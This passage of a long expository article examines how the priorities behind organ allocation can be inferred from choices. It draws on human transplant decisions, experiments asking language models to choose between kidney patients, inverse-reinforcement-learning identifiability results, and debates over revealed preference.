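The same calculation in reverse shows how the treated patients would have fared without surgery. If doctors were only maximising survival, no group of untreated patients should stand to gain more from surgery on average than any group of treated patients. Bhattacharya found evidence against this, since smokers needed a higher expected survival than non-smokers of similar age to qualify for surgery.

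That conclusion holds only if the trial patients and the other patients came from the same population and doctors judged the gains correctly. Surgeons who underestimated how much smokers would gain could have produced the same pattern without valuing smokers' lives any less.

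## Language models choosing between kidney patients

Surgeons may misjudge a patient's prognosis, but an investigator who asks a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to choose between two patients can specify that both have the same prognosis. The investigator can also describe any pair of patients, repeat or reword the question, and ask the model to state its priorities. Three studies have done some of this with kidney patients, but none had the model weigh a direct measure of need against a measure of benefit.

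Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (*Who Gets the Kidney?*, 2026) gave nine models pairs of invented patients. Murray, Kim and colleagues (*Ethical AI on the Waitlist*, 2025) used OPTN records of real donors and candidates. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (*The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, 2026) asked about patients who differed only in their past behaviour.

| Study | What differed between patients | Need and benefit | Models |
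|---|---|---|---|
| Dickerson and colleagues | Age, drinking, dependents, other health problems; in one experiment, years of life gained | Need equal in most experiments; benefit stated in one | Nine from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 |
| Murray and colleagues | Age, waiting time, home state, blood type, predicted survival after a transplant, sex, ethnicity | No direct measure of either | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Pro |
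| Hosseini and colleagues | Past smoking, drinking or drug use | Both equal | Twelve, from Llama 3.3 (December 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |

Age can be a proxy for benefit, because younger patients usually have more years to gain. In most of Dickerson and colleagues' questions, every patient was likely to die within a year without the kidney. A preference for younger patients could therefore reflect either a concern for benefit or a preference for youth itself. The newest models in the three studies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were released in April 2026, so these results do not cover models from the second half of that year.

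### Age, drinking and dependents

For their first experiment, Dickerson and colleagues used 14 pairs of patients that people had judged in an earlier study. The patients were 18 to 90 years old, had up to two dependents and had consumed up to two alcoholic drinks a day before diagnosis. Nine pairs differed in one attribute and five in more than one. Each model judged all 14 pairs 60 times.

Like most people, the models generally chose younger patients and lighter drinkers, but they differed in how they treated dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the patient with fewer dependents. GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models chose the patient with more when the patients were otherwise the same, but their choices differed from people's when the patients also differed in age or drinking.

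People also disagreed with one another far more than each model varied from run to run. Across the 14 pairs, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for eight of the models. Asking a model the same question repeatedly therefore adds little information. If it picks the same patient 60 times, the last 59 answers give the same inequality as the first. An analyst would learn more by varying the patients until the model's choice changes.

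A second experiment used eight patient profiles. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and either was healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Each model compared all 28 pairs 30 times, and 289 people had compared the same pairs. People generally put age before drinking, but they sometimes chose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Many of the models put drinking first.

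Dickerson and colleagues describe several models' choices as nearly lexicographic. The published win rates imply that DeepSeek-R1 chose the younger patient in about 96% of the pairs that differed in age, and that Llama 3.3 chose the lighter drinker in about 95% of the pairs that differed in drinking. However, an additive score with 4 points for youth, 2 for light drinking and 1 for good health would rank the eight profiles in the same order as a lexicographic rule that compares age first, then drinking, then health.

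Another set of questions gave the years of life each patient would gain, a direct measure of benefit. Models and people agreed closely when one patient was better on every attribute. When attributes conflicted, the models gave more weight than people did to years gained and to the hours a patient could work afterwards, and less to waiting time and obesity. This set of questions comes closest to testing the balance between need and benefit, but waiting time is a poor measure of need, as the early US liver rules showed.

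### Order, memory and missing data

In the first two experiments, models could see their earlier answers, much as human participants could remember theirs. Without this history, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first. Given a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in equal health, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked whichever patient was labeled A. An analyst who never swapped the labels could mistake this for a priority based on age or drinking.

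In the 14-pair experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient changed in 36% of pairs when Patient B was described first. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preferences stayed the same however the order or memory was changed. Nearly all the reversals across models occurred in pairs where the two patients had different numbers of dependents, so the findings on age and drinking are more reliable than those on dependents.

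Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At the default of 1, GPT-4o chose the lighter drinker in all 60 runs of one pair, but at 0 and 2 it chose the heavier drinker every time. Five other models also reversed on this pair, and all six reversed on one pair that differed in dependents. A temperature of 0 should usually produce the answer that was almost unanimous at 1, so temperature alone is an unlikely cause. The runs at 0 and 2 may have swapped the positions of the patients in those two pairs.

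In a more realistic task, Murray and colleagues found that leaving out patients' blood type, height and weight greatly changed how often models chose white patients. For each of 20 donated kidneys, they gave a model the records of 15 compatible candidates and asked it to choose the best one, repeating the question 15 times with the list in three different orders. White patients made up 41% of the candidates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose a white patient in 40% of trials with the full data, but in only 16% without those three details. Gemini 2.0 Pro's rate rose from 27% to 47%.

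The 300 trials in each condition cover only 20 lists, so different choices on a few lists could explain much of these shifts. Ethnicity may also correlate with other facts in real records, such as home state. A more direct test would change only the ethnicity on a record, which is possible with a language model but not with past hospital decisions.

### Indecision as a response

A forced choice doesn't show whether the decision was close, so Dickerson and colleagues repeated the 14-pair experiment with an option to flip a coin. People used it across most of the pairs, while the models rarely did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, but much less than people did. The models still rarely chose the option when the team reworded it as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information".

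Hosseini and colleagues found the opposite with a mostly newer set of models. In their kidney question, one patient had smoked, drunk heavily or used drugs but had since stopped, and a doctor expected both patients to recover equally well and live equally long. The models chose to decide randomly in 82.6% of trials, while 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful history. In a test of five models, the models chose the random option 79.3% of the time under its original wording and 73.5% when the team called it a coin flip.

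Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast to the patient characteristics used in each study. Patients in the earlier study differed in age, dependents or health, which gave models what they call a legitimate basis for choosing. But some of the earlier pairs differed only in drinking, and models still tended to choose the lighter drinker. Those questions did not state that the patients had the same prognosis, so models may have treated past drinking as a sign of a worse result after surgery. The results could also differ because the later study used newer models. Testing the same models on both sets of questions would distinguish between these explanations.

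A model might choose a coin flip because it gives past behaviour no weight, rather than because it finds two strong considerations finely balanced. The patients were otherwise identical, so such a model would have no reason to prefer either one. The models' other answers support this explanation, since they rated the unfairness of deciding by past behaviour at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people.

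### Stated priorities beside choices

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) distinguishes the principles a model states when asked general questions from how it decides concrete cases. In the study by Hosseini and colleagues, whether models' stated priorities matched their choices depended on which question the priorities came from. Models rated patients' responsibility for their harmful behaviour at 4.43 out of 5, close to the human average of 4.42. Their ratings of unfairness would have predicted their choices better than these responsibility ratings, which alone might have led someone to expect the models to choose as people did.

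The team also examined explanations from five models. In 279 trials, a model rated the patient highly responsible but still chose randomly. In 97% of the explanations for these choices, the model acknowledged the responsibility but gave fairness as the reason to set it aside. This suggests a consistent position, although the team classified the explanations mostly by keyword search, and a model's explanation may not describe what produced its choice.

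The models' choices also depended on context. When the team asked each question without showing the earlier questions or answers, the share of random choices fell from 83% to 64%. Models chose the patient without the harmful history in 24.2% of trials if the patients had known the risks, but in only 7.5% if they had no easy way to know. People's answers changed much less.

Murray and colleagues' ranking task shows a clearer mismatch between the models' rankings and their explanations. The explanations often cited waiting time or distance from the donor. Without information on blood type, height and weight, Claude and GPT-4o ranked women higher on average, but their explanations showed no such preference. Murray and colleagues write that all three models ranked women higher, but their results table shows that Gemini ranked them lower.

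*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports large inconsistencies outside transplantation too, and these depended on the form of the question and the model. People are also inconsistent, so the paper recommends checking whether models' answers vary more than those of the people they stand in for.

### Training on human decisions

Dickerson and colleagues tested whether training could bring models' choices closer to people's. They fine-tuned four smaller models (trained them further on a specific task) on 30 decisions from each of 132 people. The total of 3,960 decisions is a small training set for a language model. They then tested the models on each person's next ten decisions.

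Training raised the models' accuracy from between 54% and 58% to between 69% and 77%. A decision tree, a simple set of if-then rules, reached 78% when fitted to the same data. When a coin flip was available, none of the models used it before training, but all did afterwards. However, more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they did not flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had.

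When the team gave GPT-4o a smaller number of examples, by putting 20 of one person's decisions in the prompt, its accuracy at predicting that person's next 20 fell from 61% to 57%. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 82%, so the examples contained useful information that GPT-4o did not use.

### Do people follow a fixed reward function?

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public while they chose between kidney patients. Ten gave reasons based on who would gain most and eight gave reasons based on urgency, with four people in both groups. Some participants treated a long wait as a sign of urgency, while others thought it fair to serve people in turn. If a model were fitted to their choices, its weight on waiting time would therefore combine need with fairness.

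Half the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed the facts before weighing them. A reward function can represent some of these transformations. For example, several people cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, which a reward function can record as yes or no. It can also give dependents more weight when the patient is young.

One participant put years of life gained first and considered dependents only if the years were close. This rule, a lexicographic order with a threshold, can produce circular preferences, which a function that scores each patient cannot fit. Four participants changed their opinions during the interview, so a function that fitted their early answers might not have fitted later ones. Most participants felt that assigning weights described their approach well but could not give precise weights.

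A reward function could still predict people's choices well despite these interviews. People's explanations may differ from how they decide, and two of the three comparisons came from earlier research in which many people had changed their answers. The neural network's 82% accuracy suggests that an individual's choices can be fairly regular when patients differ in only three attributes. But a single set of weights for the human side of the comparison averages over people who use different rules, so it may not describe any of them.

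### Setting need against benefit

An investigator could measure a model's exchange rate directly by giving it a sequence of choices that hospital records contain only by chance. In the opening example, patient A has the greater need and B the greater benefit. Suppose a model chooses A, and the investigator raises B's benefit step by step until the model switches to B. If it switches when B would gain 1,700 days more than A, the exchange rate is 5, because their needs differ by 340 days. Swapping the labels and rewording the question would show whether the switching point is stable, and other pairs could help distinguish weights from thresholds.

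*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) applies a related method to emergency triage. The researchers had models estimate the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, separately, make a recommendation. They then calculated how much worse a missed emergency must be than an unnecessary referral to best explain the recommendations. For example, if a model recommends emergency care once the probability exceeds 10%, it treats one missed emergency as equal to nine unnecessary referrals. Like the PROGRESA method, this separates forecasts from values. Two models could disagree about a patient because they estimate the risk differently or weigh the errors differently.

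### From a hypothetical answer to a real allocation

None of these answers determined who received an organ. Dickerson and colleagues left blood type and distance out of their questions and assumed that patients were likely to die within a year without a kidney. Keswani and colleagues used a milder premise, telling their participants that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. A model might weigh age differently if waiting were less dangerous.

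Murray and colleagues used more realistic records, but the models made basic errors with them. When the team supplied rules for matching blood type, height and weight, the models judged only 80% to 88% of kidney and patient pairs correctly. What looks like a priority in the models' choices could therefore partly reflect mistakes about which patients were compatible.

Some institutions are already exploring the use of generative AI in organ allocation. Murray and colleagues cite a 2024 announcement by the Duke Institute for Health Innovation. A working system would have its own instructions and fuller records, and staff might be able to overrule it. Removing the chat history alone reversed the order of age and drinking in two models, so priorities inferred from a questionnaire may not carry over to such a system. A hospital would have to test the complete system on its own cases, and again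 whenever the underlying model changed.

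## Different priorities that produce the same choices

An investigator who can ask a chooser any question, as with a language model, can narrow down its priorities further than hospital records allow. Well-chosen questions remove some ambiguities, but others remain no matter how many choices the investigator collects, and the investigator can resolve those only by assuming something about the chooser.

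### Scale and randomness

As the four-patient example showed, choices alone can't separate how large the weights are from how consistently the chooser applies them, because only the product α × (r(x) − r(y)) affects the probabilities. Suppose the fitted weights on need and benefit are 0.01 and 0.002 at one hospital and 0.02 and 0.004 at another. The second hospital might give both criteria twice as much weight, or it might apply the same priorities more consistently.

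A hospital with a higher α might have fewer reasons for its choices that the record leaves out. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economics and machine learning arrived at the same formula but explain the randomness in choices differently. In the economists' version, choosers make no mistakes, and their behaviour looks random only because they know things that the analyst doesn't. A hospital with a low α may therefore be careless, or it may be acting on knowledge of its patients that isn't in the record.

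Adding the same amount to every option's reward also leaves the differences unchanged. According to *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), the logarithm of the choice probabilities is a reward that always fits. If a system chooses patient A over patient B 78% of the time, this reward is −0.248 for A and −1.514 for B. The logistic formula converts the difference of 1.266 back to 78%. But this reward only restates how often the system chose each patient, so a perfect fit is no evidence that a reward function describes anyone's reasons.

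Random errors in a system's choices can help reveal its priorities. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that unlimited comparisons with logistic errors narrow down the reward more than unlimited error-free ones. Error-free comparisons reveal only which option scores higher, while the frequency of errors also reveals by how much. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the errors. For example, if a chooser picks the higher-scoring patient 90% of the time regardless of the size of the gap, the logistic model would estimate every gap as ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and these estimates would not reflect the gaps' real sizes.

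### A cone of compatible weights

The two choices in the opening example placed the exchange rate between 3.1 and 12. On a graph of *n* against *b*, the weights compatible with both choices fill a wedge between the lines *n* = 3.1*b* and *n* = 12*b*. Mathematicians call this wedge a cone because multiplying any point in it by a positive number gives another point in it.

*Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) describes the same pattern in any problem where a chooser optimises a weighted sum within fixed linear limits. For almost every set of weights, the best decision is a single corner of the set of possible decisions, and a whole cone of weights makes that corner best. Observing the same decision repeatedly helps if the records are inaccurate, but it can't shrink the cone. Likewise, a choice between two new patients narrows the rates of exchange between benefit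 and need only if some of the rates that fit the past choices would favour one patient and some the other.

Analysts often want a single number, and Ahmadi and colleagues cite recent methods that pick a central member of the cone. In the example, the direction midway between the two edges gives a rate of 5.0 days of benefit per day of need. If the analyst measures benefit in weeks instead of days, the midway direction gives a rate equivalent to 6.3 days, even though the choices are the same. Ahmadi and colleagues avoid this dependence on units by reporting the whole cone.

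Even when the data single out one set of weights, the estimate can be fragile, which Cha treats as a separate problem from uniqueness. Suppose the needier patient in two pairs has 100 fewer days left, and the other patient would gain 200 more days in one pair and 210 more in the other. With *n* at 0.01 and *b* at 0.002, the differences in reward are 0.60 and 0.58. Two equations determine two weights, so both are identifiable:

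100*n* − 200*b* = 0.60

100*n* − 210*b* = 0.58

But if the analyst estimates the first difference as 0.65, the solution becomes *n* = 0.0205 and *b* = 0.007, and the exchange rate falls from 5 to 2.9. That error amounts to misestimating how often the needier patient wins by about one percentage point. The exchange rate is this sensitive because the two pairs have similar ratios of need to benefit. Pairs with very different ratios would make it much less sensitive to such errors.

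### A third choice

The opening choices also fitted a lexicographic rule with any threshold from 50 days to just under 340. Suppose a third liver could go to patient G, who would live 60 days without it and gain 940, or to patient H, who would live 400 days without it and gain 5,940. G and H differ in need by 340 days, as A and B did, but they differ in benefit by 5,000 days.

Under an additive score, G's lead over H is 340*n* − 5,000*b*. The earlier choices require *n* to be less than 12*b*, so the lead is less than 4,080*b* − 5,000*b*, or −920*b*, and every additive score still allowed picks H. Every lexicographic rule still allowed picks G, because the 340-day difference exceeds the rule's threshold, so benefit does not affect the choice.

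If the system chooses H without error, it is not following any of those threshold rules. That choice leaves the range of exchange rates at 3.1 to 12, because it requires only a rate below 14.7. If the system chooses G instead, no additive score in days of need and benefit fits all three choices.

Choosing G would not prove that the order is lexicographic, however. A score could count the square root of benefit, so that each extra day matters less than the one before. For the three choices, such a score would need:

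- A over B: *n*/*b* above 0.041
- C over D: *n*/*b* below 0.203
- G over H: *n*/*b* above 0.137

Any ratio from 0.137 to 0.203 satisfies all three. At 0.17, H would rank above G if H gained about 7,800 days instead of 5,940, so enough benefit could still outweigh the gap in need. An investigator could keep raising H's benefit, but a finite series of choices can show only that no benefit tried was enough. Hüyük and colleagues claimed that for US livers no benefit could ever outweigh a 65-day gap in need, which no record of choices could prove.

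The way benefit is measured may also make this test impossible. Goudsmit and colleagues and the UK liver score both count survival over only five years, or about 1,825 days, so a 5,000-day gap between two patients can't appear in such data, even if their real prospects differ by that much.

### Missing criteria and unavailable patients

A criterion that the analyst leaves out does not disappear from the choices. Suppose a system gives weight *d* to each mile that a patient is closer to the donor hospital, and patients with an extra day of need tend to be *c* miles closer. If distance is otherwise unrelated to need and benefit, the difference in score between two patients is:

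*n* × (need gap) + *b* × (benefit gap) + *d* × (miles closer)

= (*n* + *cd*) × (need gap) + *b* × (benefit gap) + unexplained variation

An analyst without data on distance will therefore estimate the weight on need, relative to *b*, as roughly *n* + *cd*. With *n* at 0.004, *b* at 0.002, *d* at 0.005 and *c* at 0.4, the apparent exchange rate is 3 instead of 2. If needier patients tend to be 0.8 miles further away per day of need, the apparent weight on need is zero, although the system gives it twice the weight of benefit. More data would make these wrong estimates more precise. Adding distance to the model would correct them, unless distance and need always moved together exactly, in which case only *n* + *cd* could be estimated.

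A low weight on benefit can also reflect inattention. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) separates how much a feature matters to a person teaching a robot from how closely the person attends to it. The teacher first demonstrates a task freely, then gives extra demonstrations with instructions to attend to neglected features. The method assumes that both sets of demonstrations reflect the same reward. A similar test for surgeons would compare their decisions before and after each offer included a forecast of benefit. If the weight on benefit rose, the earlier weight probably reflected missing information as much as the surgeons' values.

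Ignoring constraints produces another error. An organ deteriorates in transit, so some patients on a list are too far away to receive it in time. Suppose patient J has 40 days left and would gain 800 days from a liver, while patient K has 400 days left and would gain 900. J is too far away, so K gets the liver without the system having to choose between them. An analyst who treats J as a real option will infer that 100*b* > 360*n*, so a day of need counts for less than 0.28 days of benefit. This contradicts the earlier minimum of 3.1, and including the case in a logistic model would lower the estimated weight on need.

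*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines mistakes about which options were available. Some kinds change the inferred reward, while others neither help nor harm on average. In the liver example, omitting a patient who could have received the organ removes a valid inequality but adds no false one. When analysts are unsure whether an organ could have reached a patient in time, it is therefore usually safer to leave that patient out.

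Some apparent constraints are policies. There is a physical limit to how far a lung can travel, but a committee chose the 250-mile circle in the 2018 lung rule. If an analyst excludes everyone outside the circle, the inferred weights describe priorities among nearby patients. If the analyst includes them, the weights also reflect the committee's decision to favour proximity.

### Rational, anti-rational or neither

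The scale of the reward can also be negative. Because (−α) × (−r) equals α × r, the logistic formula gives the same probabilities for a chooser with reward r who usually picks the option with the higher reward and for a chooser with reward −r who usually picks the option with the lower reward. Analysts rule out the second case by assuming that α is positive.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a chooser by a reward function and a "planner", which turns any reward into behaviour and so contains all the chooser's rationality, biases and errors. The analyst sees only the behaviour. For the first two livers, all the following pairs fit:

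| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 0.002 per day of benefit, minus 0.01 per day of survival without a transplant | Picks the patient with the higher reward |
| The negative of that reward | Picks the patient with the lower reward |
| 1 for giving the livers to A and C, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the higher reward |
| 0 for everything | Gives the livers to A and C whatever the reward |

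A theorem shows that any reward is compatible with any behaviour. For any reward, one can define a planner (the rule that turns a reward into choices) that ignores the reward and always produces the recorded behaviour. A reward for giving livers to patients with long surnames would therefore fit an allocation system's past choices as well as a reward for benefit or need. Observing the system in more situations does not necessarily help, because the planner can be defined to produce the observed behaviour in those as well.

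When several explanations fit the same choices, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Reversing the sign of both adds only a short instruction to that program, so the anti-rational pair is about as simple as the rational one.

No pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than those in the last two rows of the table. Each of those takes little more than a description of the behaviour, and any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate it. A realistic account would probably be longer, because it would have to specify which biases affect the chooser and how strongly. Armstrong and Mindermann support this last claim with examples but leave it as a conjecture. Their other results hold for any programming language in which a few basic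 operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. Someone could invent a language in which the right pair is the shortest, but they would have to know the right pair first.

People nevertheless judge one another's aims every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others want and how competently they pursue it. They call these "normative assumptions" because they cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

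We can dismiss the idea that a transplant network tries to waste organs and fails, but only with evidence from outside its record of choices, such as its published aims and its efforts to reduce deaths. Less extreme combinations of goals and mistakes are harder to dismiss. Suppose surgeons expect patients to gain only half as many days as they do. An analyst who uses accurate forecasts and finds an exchange rate of 5 would be wrong about the surgeons' values, because the rate is 2.5 when measured against the gains the surgeons expected. Asking surgeons to predict survival would help separate their beliefs from their priorities, as with the language models that estimated risk and recommended treatment separately.

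### Rewards that cancel over time

More rewards become indistinguishable when each decision affects later ones. Suppose a chooser gives the next period's reward γ times the weight of the current one, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Let *N*₀ be the number of critically ill patients on the list at the start, *N*₁ the number one period later, and so on. Now add a bonus to the reward in each period *t*:

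bonus = *k* × (*N*ₜ − γ*N*ₜ₊₁)

With γ close to 1, this pays about *k* points for each reduction in the number of critically ill patients, which looks like concern for need. But the discounted total is:

*k*(*N*₀ − γ*N*₁) + γ*k*(*N*₁ − γ*N*₂) + γ²*k*(*N*₂ − γ*N*₃) + … = *k* × *N*₀

Everything after the first term cancels, and no decision can change *N*₀, so the bonus has no effect on the best choices, however large *k* is. This technique is known as potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general result that expert behaviour identifies the reward only up to a shift of this kind. The analyst could therefore recover a reward that includes bonuses for helping critically ill patients from the choices of a system that gave those patients no special weight.

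The ambiguity is harmless as long as nobody uses the reward under different conditions. Suppose the chooser's γ is 0.99, but someone applies the recovered reward with a γ of 0.98. The bonuses no longer cancel, leaving a penalty of 0.01*k* for each critically ill patient on the next list. If *k* is 1,000, the penalty is ten points per patient, which could easily override everything else in the reward.

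Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this can happen however small the error in γ. They show that a tiny mistake about the chooser's γ, or about how actions affect later situations, can produce an error of about 0.5 or more on a 0-to-1 scale of distance between rewards. These are worst cases, and an analyst who ruled out very large bonuses would often do better. They matter most when someone infers priorities under one allocation rule and uses them to predict choices under another.

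### When the model of the chooser is wrong

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) defines precisely when a model is close enough. A model is robust to a particular mistake if an analyst with unlimited data would still recover a reward equivalent to the true one. Whether a model is robust therefore depends on which rewards count as equivalent.

The 2024 results show that the multi-step version of the logistic model correctly identifies the best actions for any chooser who sometimes takes every action but takes the best ones most often. This includes the chooser who was right 90% of the time whatever the gap. Trade-offs such as the exchange rate depend on ranking every possible course of action correctly, and for that the model can be wrong only about the value of α. A model that assumes perfectly optimal choices tolerates no error by either standard.

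These theorems assume that the reward can take any form. An additive score is much more restricted, so it can fail even on the easier task, as the fitted lung score did when it ranked candidates outside zone A above those inside it.

### Assumptions that narrow the answer

Economists accept strong assumptions about decision-makers partly because they want to predict the effects of untried policies. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars had long been high and varied little. Researchers inferred drivers' preferences from choices made under those taxes, then used those preferences to simulate the effects of lower taxes.

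Analysts commonly assume a fixed reward for one reference action. For example, they might set the reward for declining an organ to zero in every situation, so that they can no longer add bonuses that cancel out. If declining is actually worse for sicker patients, this assumption will bias the other estimated rewards.

Comparing choices made in different circumstances can also rule out some explanations. In the opening example, the first liver might have gone to A because another would arrive on day 100, in time for B. If the system also chooses A when no other liver is coming, that explanation fails, and the choice becomes evidence about the weight on need. This comparison assumes that the system's priorities stayed the same while the supply of organs changed. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity whenever each can rule out something the other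 can't, and they therefore suggested using data from several environments.

Limiting the kinds of priorities under consideration can also help. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, estimate how much a policymaker cares about whoever is worst off. They assume that the policymaker ranks decisions by a power mean of the utilities, *u*, that each person would receive:

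*M* = (*w*₁*u*₁^*p* + *w*₂*u*₂^*p* + …)^(1/*p*)

The weights *w* add up to one and show how much each person counts. *M* is the ordinary weighted average when *p* is 1 and the weighted geometric mean when *p* is 0. As *p* falls, people with less utility count for more, and as it approaches minus infinity, only the worst-off person matters.

The first two livers show how choices can narrow down *p*. Let utility be the number of days each patient lives, give both patients equal weight and ignore later livers. Giving the first liver to A results in 1,000 days for A and 400 for B, while giving it to B results in 60 and 2,400. The second option has the higher average, so choosing A requires *p* to be below about 0.34. Giving the second liver to C results in 1,300 days for C and 50 for D, while giving it to D results in 100 and 650. The geometric means are equal, so choosing C requires *p* to be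 above zero. Together, the choices put *p* between zero and about 0.34, which suggests moderate concern for the worse-off patient. Choosing H over G for another liver would narrow the range again, because it requires *p* to be above about 0.01.

Pardeshi and colleagues proved that a realistic number of comparisons is enough to predict a policymaker's other choices well. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of people affected if the analyst knows everyone's weights, and slightly faster than the number of people if not. Random errors in the recorded choices increase the number needed. By their bound, it is about 1.6 times as high if 10% of the choices are wrong, and 25 times as high if 40% are wrong.

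One test of the method used data from a US charity that distributes donated food. An earlier project had estimated how much each of 18 people, including donors, volunteers and staff, valued sending a donation to each of hundreds of organisations. The test simulated noisy decisions with *p* set to −1.62 and weights chosen at random. With more comparisons and less noise, the estimated weights approached the true ones. Estimates of *p* varied more, possibly because changing *p* has less effect on choices when it is already negative. Because a more negative *p* means more concern for the worst off, a strong concern may be harder to measure than a mild one.

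The method has not shown what the charity itself valued, because the team generated the decisions. It also assumes that the utilities are known. If the analyst of the two livers had measured utility as the square root of days lived, the upper limit on *p* would have doubled to 0.68, because (√*u*)^(2*p*) = *u*^*p*. The estimated concern for the worst off depends on how the analyst measures each person's gain, as with PROGRESA, where switching from logarithms to pesos changed the sign of a welfare weight.

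## What recovered priorities say about intended values

Stewart and colleagues warn that the priorities they recovered from the 2018 lung rankings "do not necessarily reflect policymakers' intended value judgments". A set of priorities can fit a record of choices closely even if nobody meant to adopt it. To conclude that someone did, an analyst needs at least four further premises:

- The chooser had the options that the model assumes.
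- The chooser knew the relevant facts.
- The chooser acted on its values without systematic error.
- The chooser was one agent with one set of values.

### Testing the premises

The 2018 lung data satisfy the premise about options, since each match run listed the candidates the computer ranked. PROGRESA's officials could have ranked households differently, and investigators who question language models set the options themselves. The UK liver score also ranked a definite list, although centres could refuse the result. The LORI study breaks the premise because it counts patients as possible recipients even when their blood type or distance ruled them out. For the 25-year liver study, Hüyük and colleagues first removed everyone who never received a transplant, so patients who died waiting were probably missing from the options.

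Few of the choosers knew all the relevant facts. The lung computer received every fact its rule required, but the committee that set the rule had not modelled the effects of the 250-mile circle. Nobody allocating US livers in 2019 saw the survival forecasts that the LORI study used to measure benefit. The 25-year study allows for changing knowledge, but its method can't separate a change in beliefs from a change in the rule. The UK working group had simulated deaths and years of life, though it may not have foreseen the effect on younger patients. PROGRESA's officials wrote their poverty score before the experiment had measured anyone's gains. Language models were given the facts but still misjudged which kidneys were compatible.

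The premise about error is the hardest to check, because a consistent mistake and an unusual value can produce the same choices. The lung computer applied its rule correctly. In both US liver studies, the choices reflect exception points that overcompensated cancer patients. The UK's statisticians had to revisit their formula after an update gave unexpected results. PROGRESA's score approximated an income test using other household characteristics, so it misranked some households even by its own standard. Two language models picked whichever patient was labelled A when other attributes conflicted.

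The lung rankings came from one algorithm, but both US liver studies combine the decisions of a ranking system, many hospitals and the organizations that place organs. UK livers also reached patients by several routes, and the score was only one of them. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022) reports that community meetings reviewed PROGRESA's list of eligible households and changed a few classifications. Removing the chat history reversed the priorities of two language models, even though each is a single program.

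No case clearly satisfies all four premises. The 2018 lung rankings come closest, but a computer program produced them by applying a policy. An analyst can infer that policy from the rankings but needs other evidence to learn why the committee wrote it.

### The dispute over revealed preference

Economists have argued for decades about whether choices reveal a state of mind. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer behaviour on purchases instead of utility, which nobody could observe. The theory requires only that a shopper who buys one basket of goods when a second is affordable does not buy the second when the first is affordable, and it makes no assumption about what the shopper feels or wants.

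In his 1973 essay *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, Amartya Sen objected that requiring choices to be consistent seems reasonable only because people assume a preference lies behind them. He also pointed out that people may follow a norm that conflicts with their own preferences. Suppose two prisoners would each get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither confessed. If they stay silent out of loyalty to a shared code, they act as if each cared about the other's sentence, although each may care only about his own. Similarly, a surgeon who accepts a liver for the first patient on the match run because the rules require it acts as if they shared MELD's priorities.

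The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Someone may pick the worse of two options because they wrongly believe the better one is unavailable. A hospital might decline a liver for its sickest patient because a laboratory error made the organ look unsuitable. The refusal would not be evidence of how the hospital weighs need. Hausman also argues that people have preferences between outcomes they can't choose between directly. The OPTN may prefer that hospitals accept more livers for their sickest patients, but it chooses only the ranking and the policies around it.

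Hausman treats a preference as an overall ranking that takes in everything the chooser considers relevant. Even a correctly identified preference could therefore be a poor guide to someone's medical or ethical values. For example, *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* notes that US transplant centres may avoid high-risk patients because they fear penalties for poor results. Such a centre does prefer healthier patients, but an analyst modelling its choices could mistake this fear for a belief that organs should go where they do most good.

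Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts part of the argument about belief, but holds that it only requires economists to consider the chooser's mental states when they describe the options. In the example above, an economist should describe the option the hospital turned down as a liver that appeared unsuitable. On her view, a preference can still be a pattern in behaviour. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers a different complaint, that explaining choices by patterns in choices is circular and identifies no cause. She relies on the view that a good explanation brings many facts under a few general patterns. The fitted lung score does this to some extent, since four weights reproduce about 90% of the pairwise rankings.

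Thoma's defence makes it reasonable to call recovered priorities preferences, but not intentions. It also requires knowing how each option looked to the person choosing, which most allocation records don't include.

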